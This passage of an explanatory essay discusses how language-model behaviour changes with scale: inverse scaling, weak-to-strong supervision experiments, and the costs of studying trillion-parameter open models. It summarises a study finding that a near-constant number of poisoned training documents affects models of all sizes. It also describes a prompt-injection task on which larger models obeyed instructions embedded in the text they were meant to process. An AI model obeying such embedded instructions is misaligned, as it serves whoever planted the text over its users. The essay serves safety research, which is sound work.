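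But a recovery in this sense can be very small. Memo Trap counts as one, although the largest PaLM model still did worse than chance. In Modus Tollens, the right answer is always "yes", so the smallest models' perfect scores may reflect only a tendency to answer "yes", and the later decline may be less alarming than it looks.

The trends also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining declines either reversed or levelled off. When the example also included the reasoning, PaLM models of all sizes scored nearly 100 per cent on Modus Tollens. Because one example was enough to remove these declines, they are a poor basis for predicting how a larger model will behave.

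Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and reports 115 problems from standard benchmarks on which larger models did worse. These made up 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On them, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 per cent, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 per cent. The paper describes the effect as very large, but it measured the effect on problems selected because larger models had done worse on them. Some problems would meet that condition by chance, so the size of the effect is less informative than the finding that such problems are a small minority.

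### Safety findings at different sizes

Some quantities that matter for safety hardly change with size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of harmful training documents needed to affect a model stayed nearly constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers can study a problem like this on fairly small models, although 13 billion parameters is near the bottom of the intermediate range.

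One of the contest's tasks showed the opposite pattern. It tests prompt injection, where the text a model is supposed to process contains an instruction. The model is told to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to obey anything written in them. Models improved at this until they reached about 10^21 FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to roughly 3 billion parameters. Larger models did worse because they had become good enough at following instructions to follow the ones in the sentences.

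A safety team that tested models only up to that point would have seen steady improvement and might have expected it to continue. The small models were resistant because they were incompetent, and that kind of safety doesn't last as models grow. The task was also one of the four on which PaLM's performance kept falling as the model grew, although including a solved example in the prompt made performance rise at the largest size.

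### Weak models supervising strong ones

Cotra's proposal to practise on models that surpass some people depends on whether supervision methods still work when the model becomes more capable than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

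Each experiment had three steps. The researchers first trained a small model on the right answers to a task and had it label a new set of examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the right answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

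where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels and the ceiling is the one trained on the right answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Burns and colleagues think the large model already understands the task well from the large amount of text it was trained on, and that the weak labels mostly indicate which task to do.

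How much of the gap students recovered depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10 per cent, and almost never more than 20.

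The last result is the most worrying for safety, because developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots to behave well. Burns and colleagues conclude that today's methods will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

One way to improve the results was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share recovered on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. But when the two models were close in size, this method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

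In another method, a tiny model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final student. This helped considerably on chess, where having a tiny model supervise a huge one directly had worked badly. It helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences. So models of intermediate size can be useful as steps in training as well as objects of study, but only on some tasks.

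The effect of size also depended on the task. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks would have predicted the wrong trend for the other.

These experiments also differ from the problem they represent. The large models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model might have learned things that no human has written down. It would probably also be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to repeat human errors more readily than the large models learned to repeat a small model's errors.

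Later theoretical work supports one of the paper's warnings. Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, as they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have increased the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do and concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student does better than its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

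The two papers provide a test that researchers can repeat with each new pair of models, but neither establishes that a method that works between two existing models will also work between people and a much larger model. If the share recovered stayed high as both the supervisor and the student grew, that would be much better evidence than any single result.

### What it takes to study a trillion-parameter model

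Anyone can download Kimi K2, but its parameters occupy about a terabyte at eight bits each, or half that at four. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of on-chip memory, so the four-bit version fits comfortably on one server and the eight-bit version needs a second. At Erdil's assumed rate of $3 an hour per chip, one server costs about $4,000 a week. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, so running it would cost about eight times as much.

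A university group can therefore afford to run K2 for a few weeks, look at its attention patterns and test it on anything. With a closed model, the group can only send questions and read the answers.

Changing the model is harder. Training all the parameters with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program also has to store each parameter's gradient and running averages of past gradients. For K2 that comes to about 17 terabytes, or 15 servers, not counting working memory. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

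Almost no one outside industry can afford to repeat the original training. Training K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H200 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its advertised maximum, one run would cost around $6 million. Training the 410-million-parameter Pythia would cost about $1,500 at the same rate. A study with ten random seeds, like those in Baherwani's experiments, would cost about $15,000 with Pythia and $60 million with K2.

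Some studies need checkpoints from throughout training as well as money. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia's many checkpoints to find the point at which a skill appeared. Nobody can do this with K2's public files, however many chips they have, because the Kimi Team released only two versions, one from before the final stages of training and one from after.

Smaller models can replace larger ones for much of this work, and developers rely on them for design decisions as well as learning rates. The Kimi Team, for example, used them to decide how many attention heads to give K2. In runs of up to 9 × 10^20 FLOP, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. For a text of 128,000 tokens, it would have raised the compute needed to run K2 by 83 per cent, so the team kept the smaller number. Training K2 twice to check would have been impractical, because it took more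 than 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

Small models are also good enough for developing a supervision method or finding out how a skill forms. They are a poor substitute for a particular large model when testing whether that model is safe, because results on prompt injection and the contest's other tasks show that a trend can change direction above the sizes tested.

For questions like that, testing the large model is often cheap. The 11 contest tasks contain about 37,500 questions, most of them short. Asking K3 all of them through a paid online service would probably cost less than $100, and would extend the PaLM results from 540 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. But the questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, and researchers would need to write new versions first.
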